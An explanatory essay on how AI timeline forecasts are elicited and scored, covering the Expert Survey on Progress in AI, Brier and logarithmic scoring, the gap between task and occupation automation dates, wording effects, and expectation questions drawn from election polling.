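# Surveys, Expectation Questions and Bets as Ways to Forecast AI Timelines

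## Timeline forecasts and how they are scored

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do every job that people do. Researchers, professional forecasters and traders make these forecasts, and officials and companies use them to decide how soon to prepare. Some forecasts are based on models of computing power. Many others come from asking people in one of three ways: asking for their own view, asking them to predict what others will say, or attaching a reward or a bet to the answer.

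To judge how far to trust surveys, expectation questions and bets, we would want to check their forecasts against events. To do that, we need to be clear about what a forecast of a date claims and how to score it.

### Probabilities over dates

"Human-level AI in 2043" is shorthand for a probability distribution over dates, which gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each future year. This probability never falls from one year to the next, but it need not reach 100%, since a person may think the milestone will never come. The median is the year at which the probability passes 50%.

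The best-known collection of AI timeline forecasts is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts runs among people who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, the latest round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which covers the 2023 round, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI by fixed years, a question format that tends to produce later dates.

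*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median answers in the first group were 5, 20 and 50 years, which correspond to 2028, 2043 and 2073 when counted from 2023. Each is the median answer to a separate question, but suppose one person had given all three. That person would see a 10% chance of HLMI by 2028, a 40% chance that it comes between 2028 and 2043, a 40% chance that it comes between 2043 and 2073, and a 10% chance that it comes later or never.

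A second forecaster might give 2038, 2043 and 2048 as the three years. The median is the same, but this forecaster thinks HLMI by 2028 is very unlikely and would be surprised if it hadn't arrived by 2060, while the first would find neither outcome strange. Someone who has to decide this year whether to prepare for early arrival needs the 10% year, which can't be worked out from the median alone.

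Adamczewski advises against reporting only the median year and suggests giving at least two points on the probability curve. His combined estimate from the 2023 data, for the automation of all tasks or all occupations, is 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. He also wants readers to see how far respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60%. This disagreement is different from the uncertainty within one person's forecast. A group could all agree that the date is very uncertain, or it could consist of people who are each sure of a different decade.

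A group's headline year also depends on how the individual answers are combined. Averaging the years doesn't work because a few people enter enormous numbers. On the 90% question for HLMI, the mean answer was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. Grace and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averaged the probabilities for each calendar year, which put HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points. In one bad case that Adamczewski shows, a respondent gave 90% for 150 years ahead, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such misfits barely changed the group's result. The choice between averaging the probabilities and taking their median matters more. Adamczewski takes the median, but he rates his confidence that this is an improvement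 as "very low".

### One milestone, three wordings

Here is HLMI by the end of 2035, put in each of the three ways.

| Way of asking | Wording | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion question | How likely is it that HLMI will exist by the end of 2035? | Nothing that affects the respondent; nobody scores it |
| Expectation question | When AI researchers answer that question next year, what will their median probability be? | Next year's survey |
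| Betting-style elicitation | A contract pays $1 if a named panel rules that HLMI existed by the end of 2035. What is the most you would pay for it? | The panel's ruling |

A researcher who expects faster progress than her colleagues do might answer 60% to the first question and 25% to the second, because she knows what her colleagues think. She might pay no more than 40 cents for the contract, because her money would be tied up for years and the panel might read the definition more strictly than she does. All three answers are honest and reflect the same beliefs about machines, but the second also reflects her beliefs about people, and the third reflects her beliefs about the panel and her other uses for the money.

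Here, an expectation question always means a question about what other people will say, choose or judge. The word is used more loosely in published work. For example, AI Impacts describes its respondents as giving their "expectations about the pace of AI progress", but those are opinion questions in the table's sense. In statistics, an expectation is a probability-weighted average, which is what "expected" means in "expected score" below.

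Confusing the first two rows has already led to a published error. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year series of roughly monthly surveys on AI's progress and effects. Its respondents include more than 330 experts, members of the public, and 60 "superforecasters", whom Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes as people with highly accurate records in earlier geopolitical tournaments. One LEAP item on the speed of progress was an expectation question. The comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute had to revise its report after a reader pointed out an error about this framing.

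The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. According to one of the institute's posts, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part. They forecast AI and other global risks and spent months trying to change one another's minds.

Metaculus is a scored poll. People post probabilities on a public platform, which combines them into a community forecast and scores them once the outcome is known. It involves no trading, so it counts as a form of betting only because forecasters have a score at stake.

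In prediction markets, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so the price serves as a rough probability. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while those on Manifold use play money.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. For date forecasts covering many milestones, about a tenth of the milestones should arrive by their 10% years, half by their median years and nine tenths by their 90% years.

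Calibration alone does not make someone a good forecaster. If thirty out of a hundred yes-or-no questions turn out "yes", a person who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated but has given no information about which thirty. Their forecasts lack discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

A forecaster can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. Someone who gave 60% to each of the thirty events that happened and 40% to each of the seventy that didn't would discriminate perfectly, but be badly calibrated because everything at 60% happened and nothing at 40% did. These forecasts are more useful than giving every event 30%, at least if the pattern lasts, because a reader can learn to move the 60s towards 100% and the 40s towards 0%, while no adjustment to identical forecasts can show which events are more likely.

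### Two scores, and why honesty pays

A score rolls both qualities into one number. The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probability *q* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier = (*q* − *o*)²

The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever in fact happened:

Log = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

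In both, lower is better and zero is perfect. Saying 50% earns 0.25 on the first and 0.69 on the second, whatever happens. (Some authors define the Brier score so that it comes out twice as large, or flip the sign of the logarithmic one.)

Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. The table gives the expected penalty for different probabilities they might report, calculated as 0.7 times the penalty if the event happens plus 0.3 times the penalty if it doesn't. The last column uses the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a rule that looks reasonable but isn't proper.

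| Reported probability | Expected Brier | Expected log | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | **0.21** | **0.61** | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | **0.30** |

Under the first two rules, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% does best by reporting 70%, but under plain distance the same forecaster does best by reporting 100%. With the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q* has an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* = *p*.

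Now let two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, answer the same five questions. Anna says 60% every time. Ben takes risks.

| Question | Happened? | Anna | Brier | Log | Ben | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 60% | 0.160 | 0.51 | 95% | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| 2 | No | 60% | 0.360 | 0.92 | 5% | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 0.160 | 0.51 | 90% | 0.010 | 0.11 |
| 4 | No | 60% | 0.360 | 0.92 | 10% | 0.010 | 0.11 |
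| 5 | Yes | 60% | 0.160 | 0.51 | 2% | 0.960 | 3.91 |
| Average | | | 0.240 | 0.67 | | 0.197 | 0.85 |

Anna gave each of the five events a 60% chance and three happened, so she is perfectly calibrated, but she shows no discrimination between events that happened and events that didn't. Ben correctly separated the first four events, then gave a 2% chance to the fifth, which happened. He does better than Anna on the Brier score but worse on the logarithmic score, because the Brier penalty for a single answer cannot exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as a forecaster approaches certainty in the wrong outcome.

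Whether squared error or a logarithmic score is fairer depends on how much the difference between 2% and 0.02% matters. Adamczewski prefers a logarithmic score for fitting curves to survey answers, because squared error treats a gap of five percentage points as equally bad near 50% and near 99%. In his example, where a respondent's 90% became 99.98% in the fitted curve, the squared error is only about 0.01, but by his figures the odds are off by a factor of 777. The ends of the scale matter a good deal for AI timelines, since much of the argument is over whether the chance of early arrival is 10% or almost zero.

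Five questions are also far too few to judge a forecaster. If the fifth event had not happened, Ben's average Brier score would have been 0.005, and he would have looked almost perfect. Scores on different sets of questions can't be compared directly, because some sets are easier. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for difficulty when it scores language models as forecasters. Its adjusted Brier scores were 0.131 for GPT-4 (released March 2023) and 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (released February 2025).

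### Why distant dates have no score yet

Scoring a forecast of a date means turning it into yes-or-no questions, such as "HLMI by the end of 2028?", and waiting for the answers. The forecaster whose 10%, 50% and 90% years were 2028, 2043 and 2073 gave that question a 10% chance. If 2028 ends without HLMI, this forecaster's Brier penalty is 0.01, while a sceptic who said 1% gets 0.0001. That gap is smaller than the one between Anna's and Ben's penalties on any of their five questions, even though the medians of the forecaster and the sceptic may differ by half a century. The 50% forecast, which would distinguish them, is due to be scored in 2043.

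Even then there would be only one result. If HLMI arrived in 2035, the forecaster would have been neither right nor wrong in any useful sense, since 2035 lies comfortably inside the distribution. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, and a milestone like this happens once. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, make the same point for the research organisation RAND: artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most work) has not arrived, so no one has a track record in predicting it. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text and researchers checked it, but this argument stands without any authority behind it.)

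An expectation question can be scored without waiting for the event itself. A play-money question on Manifold, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, concerned full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Traders bet on whether the next ESPAI would put the 50% date after 2080, and at one point the price implied a 69% chance that it would. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the result of the 2024 round as 2098. A forecast of 69% therefore earns a respectable Brier score of 0.10, more than seventy years before that date. But the score measures how well traders predicted AI researchers' answers, and it would be the same if full automation came in 2035.

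Only nearer-term questions can test forecasters' calibration about AI itself. ESPAI respondents also forecast when AI will be able to do narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment site from scratch, and many of the forecast dates are only a few years away. LEAP also includes near-term questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a wave of questions that covers company valuations and hiring, among other topics.

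Scoring timeline forecasts requires counting the milestones that have not been reached as well as those that have. If a hundred tasks each have a well-judged median of ten years, a handful may be done after three years, all far ahead of their medians. A critic who looks only at those will conclude that the forecasters expected much slower progress than occurred. A fair test compares the probability the forecasters gave for "within three years" with the share of all hundred tasks done by then.

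Forecasters' accuracy on long-term questions still has to be inferred from their accuracy on short-term ones. Sarma and colleagues warn that people may be well calibrated on short-term, precisely worded questions but poorly calibrated on long-term, vague ones, and timeline questions are usually both long-term and vague. Nobody has data that would settle how much skill carries over. Poor short-term results seem to be a safer basis for inference than good ones, because forecasting AI two years ahead is probably easier than forecasting it twenty years ahead. A group that has misjudged AI over two years has given little reason to trust its twenty-year forecasts.

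## Asking researchers for their own view

In what looks like the simplest of the three methods, AI Impacts asks researchers for three numbers each and calculates a date from their answers. The date depends on several steps of arithmetic, and seemingly harmless changes to the question's wording can move it by decades.

### From three answers to one forecast

Respondents to ESPAI's main timeline question first read the definition of HLMI. They are told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. They are also told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could replace every accountant counts even if no firm buys it, and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

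The assumption that science carries on undisturbed makes the forecast conditional. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on that assumption, but also sees a 20% chance of a war or pandemic that would delay it beyond then. Their overall forecast for 2047 is 40%, but the survey records 50%. The wording doesn't specify whether a treaty halting the largest AI projects would count as a disruption.

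Respondents then give three pairs of a year and a probability. Each person is randomly assigned one of two formats for the whole survey. In the fixed-probabilities format, they fill in the years for 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they fill in the probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Most other milestones use 50 years instead of 40. The 40 began as a mistake in an earlier round, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.

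Some respondents misread the questions. Of nearly 17,800 sets of answers about milestones in the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues removed 555 in which the probability fell in later years, which is impossible for an event that only has to happen once. They removed another 117 in which the three probabilities added up to 100, from people who had made the first mistake elsewhere and had probably treated the numbers as shares of a whole. When someone typed "2033" in answer to a question asking for a number of years, the researchers changed it to 10. They replaced "never" with 100 million years, and report that the choice of number did not affect the results.

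The analysts then fit a gamma curve to each person's answers. Its two parameters are a shape, which governs how slowly the probability starts to rise, and a scale, which stretches the curve along the time axis. They are chosen to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities.

Take two invented respondents. Clara gets the fixed-probabilities format and answers 5, 15 and 35 years. David gets the fixed-years format and answers 5%, 15% and 40%. Both happen to lie close to a gamma curve with a shape of 2, for which the probability of HLMI within *t* years has a simple formula, where *s* is the scale:

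P(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/*s*) × e^(−*t*/*s*)

Clara's curve, with a scale of 9, gives 10.7% at 5 years, 49.6% at 15 and 90.0% at 35. David's, with a scale of 29, gives 4.7%, 15.2% and 40.1% at his three dates. Most real answers fit a curve less closely. The group forecast for each year is the average of the two curves.

| Years ahead | Clara's curve | David's curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 5% | 18% |
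| 20 | 65% | 15% | 40% |
| 26 | 78% | 23% | 50% |
| 40 | 94% | 40% | 67% |
| 80 | 100% | 76% | 88% |

The group's 50% date is about 26 years ahead. Averaging Clara's 50% date (15 years ahead) with David's (49) would have given 32, so the two methods give different results even with only two people. Nearly all of the group's early probability comes from Clara, and all of its doubt about the far future comes from David.

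David's 49 years is an extrapolation. His answers stopped at a 40% chance within 40 years, and the rest of his curve comes from the gamma distribution. Another family of curves could agree with all three of his answers and still give a different 50% year.

The 2047 date for HLMI comes from applying this procedure to 1,714 respondents.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The format wouldn't matter for a perfectly consistent person, since the answers in both formats are points on the same curve. If Clara had received the fixed-years format, she would have had to answer about 31%, 65% and 94%, the values in the table, to be consistent.

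Real respondents' answers depend on the question format. In 2023, the combined curve reached 50% after 17 years (2040) for those who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and after 34 years (2057) for those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. (The 17 comes from averaged curves, so it differs from the median typed answer of 20 years.) More than 800 people answered in each format, and they were assigned at random, so a difference of opinion between the two groups can't plausibly explain the gap.

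Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) had already reported this effect in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 round. They found it in all their prediction questions and in their pilot studies. For HLMI, they ran a regression on each respondent's 50% date, controlling for region, gender, seniority and citations. The fixed-probabilities format lowered the number of years by about 29% (a drop of 0.34 in the logarithm). The evidence for that figure was fairly weak (p = 0.044), but fixed years gave later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

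Explanations for this are guesses. People asked for the year by which HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving may assume that it will arrive and look for a date. People asked about the next ten years can give a low probability and move on, and low probabilities at 10 and 20 years shift the whole curve toward later dates. The choice of years may also matter, because "within 10 years" may suggest something soon and therefore unlikely.

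There is no good reason to prefer either format. The 2016 paper reports that earlier work on forecasting found similar differences but didn't show which format gives more accurate predictions, and Grace and colleagues wrote in the preprint on the 2023 round that they didn't know either. They give the two equal weight, which is reasonable given that uncertainty, but it means that the published 2047 lies between two groups' answers and depends on the decision to split respondents evenly. If AI Impacts had used only the fixed-probability format, the headline date would have been 2040.

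The survey could help to show which format is better, because respondents also use both formats to date dozens of narrower tasks, and many of those dates are only a few years away. If one format gives better forecasts for the tasks, that would be some reason to prefer it for HLMI, although a format that works well five years ahead might not work well thirty years ahead.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

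A larger gap opens up between HLMI and FAOL, where AI Impacts asks about jobs in place of tasks. The instructions to ignore the advantages of being human and to think about feasibility are the same. These are the years in which the averaged curves reach 50%:

| Survey round | HLMI (all tasks) | FAOL (all occupations) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
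| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

This order seems wrong. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up surgery, teaching or plumbing. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and a consistent forecaster would give it at least as high a probability by any given year.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They list several possible causes, some of which can be tested with their own data.

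Perhaps respondents understand the two definitions differently. A job might be more than its tasks if someone has to choose them, put them in order and take responsibility for the result. Choosing and ordering could count as tasks too, but busy respondents may not read the definitions that strictly. Grace and colleagues suspect two other misreadings, based on testing their questions. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may give the date when employers adopt the machines, despite the instruction.

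Physical work doesn't explain much of why respondents put FAOL so late. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, but they put FAOL 93 years away. When asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated, they most often named one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). They also gave a later date for automating "AI researcher", a desk job, than for HLMI.

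This last result concerns a single occupation, and the gap for that occupation was already wide in the 2016 round. The averaged curves put the automation of AI research 80 years away for respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 years for Asia and 124 years for North America. For the whole sample, HLMI was 45 years away, even though it includes everything an AI researcher does. So the late forecasts for FAOL can't come only from the word "all", or from one hard-to-automate occupation that nobody thinks of when asked about tasks.

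Slow adoption is only a slightly better explanation. The same respondents expected machines to be able to drive trucks within 10 to 13 years, so they weren't adding decades for trucking companies to change their fleets. It would also be odd to add decades for AI laboratories, which have strong reasons to use the technology early.

The questions also come with different preambles. Only respondents asked about HLMI are told to assume that science continues undisturbed, so the FAOL group may have been allowing for wars and collapses. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the FAOL curve doesn't reach 20% until 2051, so it is below 20% in 2047, when the HLMI curve is at 50%. If the two groups have the same view of AI, and a disruption would rule out automation by 2047, the FAOL group would have to see a chance of more than 60% of such a disruption by then to bring 50% down below 20%. Some researchers may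 be that pessimistic, but it's hard to believe that the group as a whole is.

Respondents reach the FAOL question after estimating automation dates for truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, and then for a job they think will be among the last to be automated. They therefore have a hard case in mind, while the HLMI group reads "every task" without any examples. The order could easily push FAOL later. It is less clear that it could do so for AI researcher, since respondents answer that question before the one about the last occupation. AI Impacts has kept the wording nearly identical from round to round, which is good for measuring change but leaves the effect of order untested. A simple experiment could test it by asking some people about FAOL without the examples, and others about HLMI after them.

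The remaining possibility is that respondents don't consider what their forecasts for tasks imply for jobs. People who get one question generally don't get the other, so they don't have to reconcile "every task by 2047" with "every job by 2116." People may miss such implications even within one block of questions. In 2016, the averaged curves for respondents who had studied in Asia put full automation of labor (FAOL) 104 years away and automation of the AI researcher job 109 years away, which would mean all jobs were automated before one of them was. Consistent individuals couldn't produce that result, although skipped questions and badly fitting curves could account for a five-year reversal, and only 97 people in the whole sample answered the FAOL question.

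My best reading of this evidence is that "task" and "occupation" bring different pictures to mind, though that would be hard to prove from the survey alone. AI researchers spend their days watching systems improve on well-defined tasks. The word "occupation" probably makes them think of a colleague's whole working week.

A third estimate avoids both words. Grace and colleagues asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. Extending each answer at a constant speed gives a median of 19 years, which is close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But this is weak evidence for choosing between them. Human-level speech recognition and planning don't together make a machine that can do every task, and people's sense of how far their own field has come is a rough opinion. Most respondents also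 said that progress had sped up during their careers, which would make a constant speed too slow.

### Other ways to combine the same answers

Adamczewski analyzed the same 2023 survey answers in a different way. AI Impacts announced the reanalysis and its open-source code in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so anyone can try further variations.

He made three changes that affect the numbers. He replaced the gamma distribution with a more flexible curve, took the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean, and pooled the answers on HLMI with those on FAOL. The table compares his result with those from the older method, which was applied to each question separately.

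| Answers and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His 50% year for FAOL under the old method is 2110, slightly earlier than the 2116 in the original paper.)

The most striking entry is 2843, though probably few respondents, if any, meant to forecast something for the twenty-ninth century. The date is so late because some respondents answered "never" or gave an enormous number of years, and their low probabilities pull down the group's mean. With enough such respondents, the mean takes centuries to reach 80%.

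A median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. If a third invented respondent, Eva, gives HLMI a 2% chance within 20 years and 20% within 80, the three probabilities at 20 years are 65%, 15% and 2%, with a mean of 27% and a median of 15%. At 80 years they are 100%, 76% and 20%, with a mean of 65% and a median of 76%. The median is lower than the mean early on and higher later, so it gives the group a steeper curve than the mean does. Adamczewski's results have the same pattern. His span from 20% to 80% is 55 years, while the older method gives 79 for HLMI and 792 for FAOL.

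Whether the mean or the median is better depends on what the summary is for. The median describes a typical respondent, and a handful of odd answers can't distort it. But it also discards the views of people who think HLMI could come very soon. The mean gives those views some weight, which is useful if these people turn out to know something. The 20% date, which matters to anyone using the survey to decide whether to prepare for early arrival, moves by 17 years, from 2031 to 2048, between the older HLMI curve and Adamczewski's. That comparison combines all three changes, so the table can't show how much each contributes. The change of curve probably contributes least, as the misfits had little effect on the group's result.

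If HLMI and FAOL describe the same event, the gap between them is an effect of wording, and it makes sense to pool both sets of answers. Using only one set means choosing one wording, and Adamczewski found that other writers had done this on a large scale. The original authors gave the two results equal prominence, but the HLMI date has had far more coverage. A LessWrong post presenting his findings is titled *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, which is fair as a complaint about coverage.

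The pooled curve is less convincing as a claim about what experts believe. If respondents had two different events in mind, it forecasts neither of them. Even if they had the same event in mind, a compromise between two inconsistent answers isn't more likely to be true than either answer just because it lies in the middle. The pooled median of 2073 usefully shows that 2047 was one result among several, but it shouldn't be quoted on its own either.

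### Percentages and odds

The largest recorded effect of wording in this area concerns the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, rather than timelines. For *Forecasting Existential Risks*, their 2023 report on the XPT, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about this risk in more than one way. In one version, people saw the odds of some rare events as examples and then answered in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, this version produced much lower estimates, and answers to the different versions differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

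On a percentage scale, 1% or 5% feels like "very unlikely", and few people would think to answer 0.00001%. Someone who has just read the odds of several rare accidents has tiny numbers to compare with. That doesn't make the lower answer more considered, since the examples may lower people's estimates just as the percentage scale raises them.

ESPAI respondents give percentages without such examples, and their median for extinction or similar outcomes is 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Grace and colleagues accept that the same thing might happen to their sample to some degree, but they argue that examples should sway AI researchers less, since they have quantitative training and know the subject. They also argue that if the 5% came only from inexperience with small probabilities, people who had thought more about AI risk should give lower figures. Those people instead gave a median of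 9% for extinction, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little.

The argument from training is plausible, though nobody has tested it on this sample. The other argument is weaker than it looks. As the preprint says in a different context, people may think a lot about AI's dangers because they are already worried, so their higher figures could reflect that worry more than anything they have learned. People can also spend years thinking about AI risk without getting any practice at telling 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000.

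AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods points out that the extinction result holds across four versions of the question, so the answer doesn't depend much on whether the wording mentions loss of control or a hundred-year limit. But all four versions ask for percentages, and in Karger's experiment the answer format and the examples together changed the results. Testing whether the format affects ESPAI's result would take a version in which some researchers answer in odds.

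For timelines, the experiment matters mostly at the ends of the curve. A 50% date concerns a probability in the middle of the scale, where percentages are natural and a millionfold error isn't possible. But someone who gives HLMI a 2% chance of arriving within five years might mean 1 in 50, or might mean "I doubt it".

### Is there a belief to measure?

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would entail full automation of labor (FAOL), so a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a less than 20% chance of FAOL by the same year can't both be good forecasts, at least if respondents took the definitions literally. One of them must be badly off, and asking more people won't reveal which. A sample of 2,778 makes the average answer to a given wording fairly certain, but it doesn't resolve the 69-year gap between the 50% dates that the two wordings produced.

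The inconsistency also suggests that many researchers don't have a date in mind before taking the survey. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive. The rest presumably work out an answer in the minute or so they spend on the question, using cues in its wording such as a fixed year, a round probability, the word "task" or a list of jobs. If so, it is a mistake to look for the format that uncovers their true belief, because they form part of that belief as they answer.

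The answers are too consistent to be random. Asking about fixed years gave later dates in every round that Grace and colleagues analysed, and the forecasts put FAOL more than half a century after HLMI four times in a row. Because people respond to wording in a regular way, comparisons that keep the wording constant are still informative. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI forecast moved earlier by more than the choice of format could hide. Even the later of the two formats gave 34 years in 2023, against 37 for both combined the year before. A survey like this is better at detecting that researchers have changed their minds, or that one group expects faster progress than another, than at producing a specific year.

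The inconsistency doesn't show that the early dates are the mistaken ones. Sceptics can point to 2116 and say that researchers give a sober answer once they think about real jobs. Someone who expects rapid progress can reply that researchers know tasks better than they know surgery or retail, so their answers about tasks deserve more weight. The survey results don't show which side is right, but they limit what either can claim, because on the averaged curves even the FAOL group gave a 10% chance by 2037, only ten years after the HLMI group's 10% date.

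AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. In practice, that means quoting the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) alongside the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and saying which question format produced any difference of a decade or two. Respondents have no reason to resolve the contradictions in their answers, because most never see the question that would reveal them and nobody loses anything by being inconsistent.

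## Asking people to predict what others will say

Pollsters can ask people whom they will vote for or who they think will win. The second is an expectation question, because the answer depends on other people's choices. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) compares how well the two questions predict American presidential races. It uses the American National Election Studies, an academic survey that asked the same people both questions, typically a month before the vote. Any difference in accuracy therefore comes from the questions, not from who answered them.

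### Who will win?

Most respondents correctly predicted the winner in 12 of the 15 presidential elections from 1952 to 2008, and most intended to vote for the winner in 11. That difference is too small to show which question predicts better. In ten of those elections, interviewers also asked respondents who would carry their own state, which gave Rothschild and Wolfers data on 345 state races from 13,208 respondents.

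| | Who will win this state? | Whom will you vote for? |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the winner, all 345 races | 279 (80.9%) | 239 (69.3%) |
| Picked the winner, 76 races where the two disagreed | 76.3% | 23.7% |
| Average error in the forecast vote share, 311 races before 2008 | 6.7 points | 11.5 points |

The expectation question did better in eight of the ten elections, tied in 2008, and did worse in 1972 because of one close race in Minnesota. The paper's introduction gives 60 correct out of 77 disagreements, but only the figures in the table fit the totals.

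The last row of the table needs a conversion, because a candidate whom two thirds of people expect to win won't get two thirds of the vote. Rothschild and Wolfers assume that each respondent has a blurred view of the candidate's final vote share and names that candidate if the blurred figure is above 50%. From the data, they estimate that the blur has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If *x* is the proportion who expect the candidate to win, the forecast is

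vote share = 0.5 + 0.15 × Φ⁻¹(*x*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. When two thirds expect a win, the forecast is about 56% of the vote. The best weighted average of the two forecasts puts 91.5% of the weight on expectations, so the usual polling question adds very little once the answers to the other are known.

Noise of 15 points means the typical respondent knows little about the race. The question still works because people know something about how their friends and relatives will vote. In Rothschild and Wolfers's model, voters answer as if each had polled twenty friends.

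Suppose a candidate has 55% support in a state. A randomly chosen voter will intend to vote for the winner 55% of the time. If she also counts the votes of twenty friends, and they are a random sample of the state, the majority of the 21 will favor the winner about 68% of the time. In a poll of 38 such voters, the average sample in these state races, most will intend to vote for the winner about 73% of the time, but most will expect the winner to win about 99% of the time. In the real polls, most respondents expected the right winner well under 99% of the time, presumably because friends tend to vote alike and neighbors share many of the same friends.

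According to Rothschild and Wolfers, the expectation question does particularly well when samples are small, and when respondents have varied acquaintances, don't all rely on the same news, and are far enough into the campaign to know what those around them think. It can also give accurate forecasts from very unrepresentative samples, because a Republican with Democratic friends can report on how those friends will vote. They suggest that prediction markets may owe some of their accuracy to the same effect, since traders bet on who they think will win rather than who they prefer. Pollsters still seldom ask the expectation question. Before the 2014 midterm elections, a writer for LSE (2014) found only one survey that asked which party would win control of Congress.

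### What researchers know about one another

AI researchers have private information about unpublished results, failed training runs and what other teams at their lab hope to release soon. A researcher who draws on what her colleagues are doing could forecast the next year or two better than one who considers only her own project.

The comparison with elections doesn't hold for distant milestones, though. Twenty friends' votes are a small sample of the votes that decide an election, whereas twenty colleagues' opinions about when HLMI will arrive are only a sample of opinion. A researcher who knew those opinions perfectly could predict the median answer in AI Impacts' survey, which AI Impacts already gets by asking people directly.

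The other conditions are also less favorable than in elections. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, so there was little sampling error for an expectation question to remove. Researchers read many of the same papers and see the same test results, so their acquaintances' views overlap more than those of voters with different sources of information. An expectation question might still help with people who never answer surveys, since respondents can report the views of colleagues who ignored the invitation. But those views might be no more accurate than anyone else's.

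### Answers that are more common than people expect

Drazen Prelec, a behavioral scientist at MIT, found a way to learn more from people's predictions of what others will say by comparing those predictions with the actual answers. With Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, he proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule, which selects the answer that more people give than the group predicted.

Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and assume most others will agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect many others to get it wrong. The group therefore underestimates how many will say no, and the rule selects the correct answer even if only a minority chose it. On questions with known answers, including the capitals of other states, the rule beat majority voting.

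Suppose a panel is asked whether an unreleased AI system has passed a difficult test. Forty percent say yes, but on average the panelists expected only 25% to say yes. The surprisingly popular rule gives "yes" because that answer got more votes than the panelists predicted, even though a majority voted "no".

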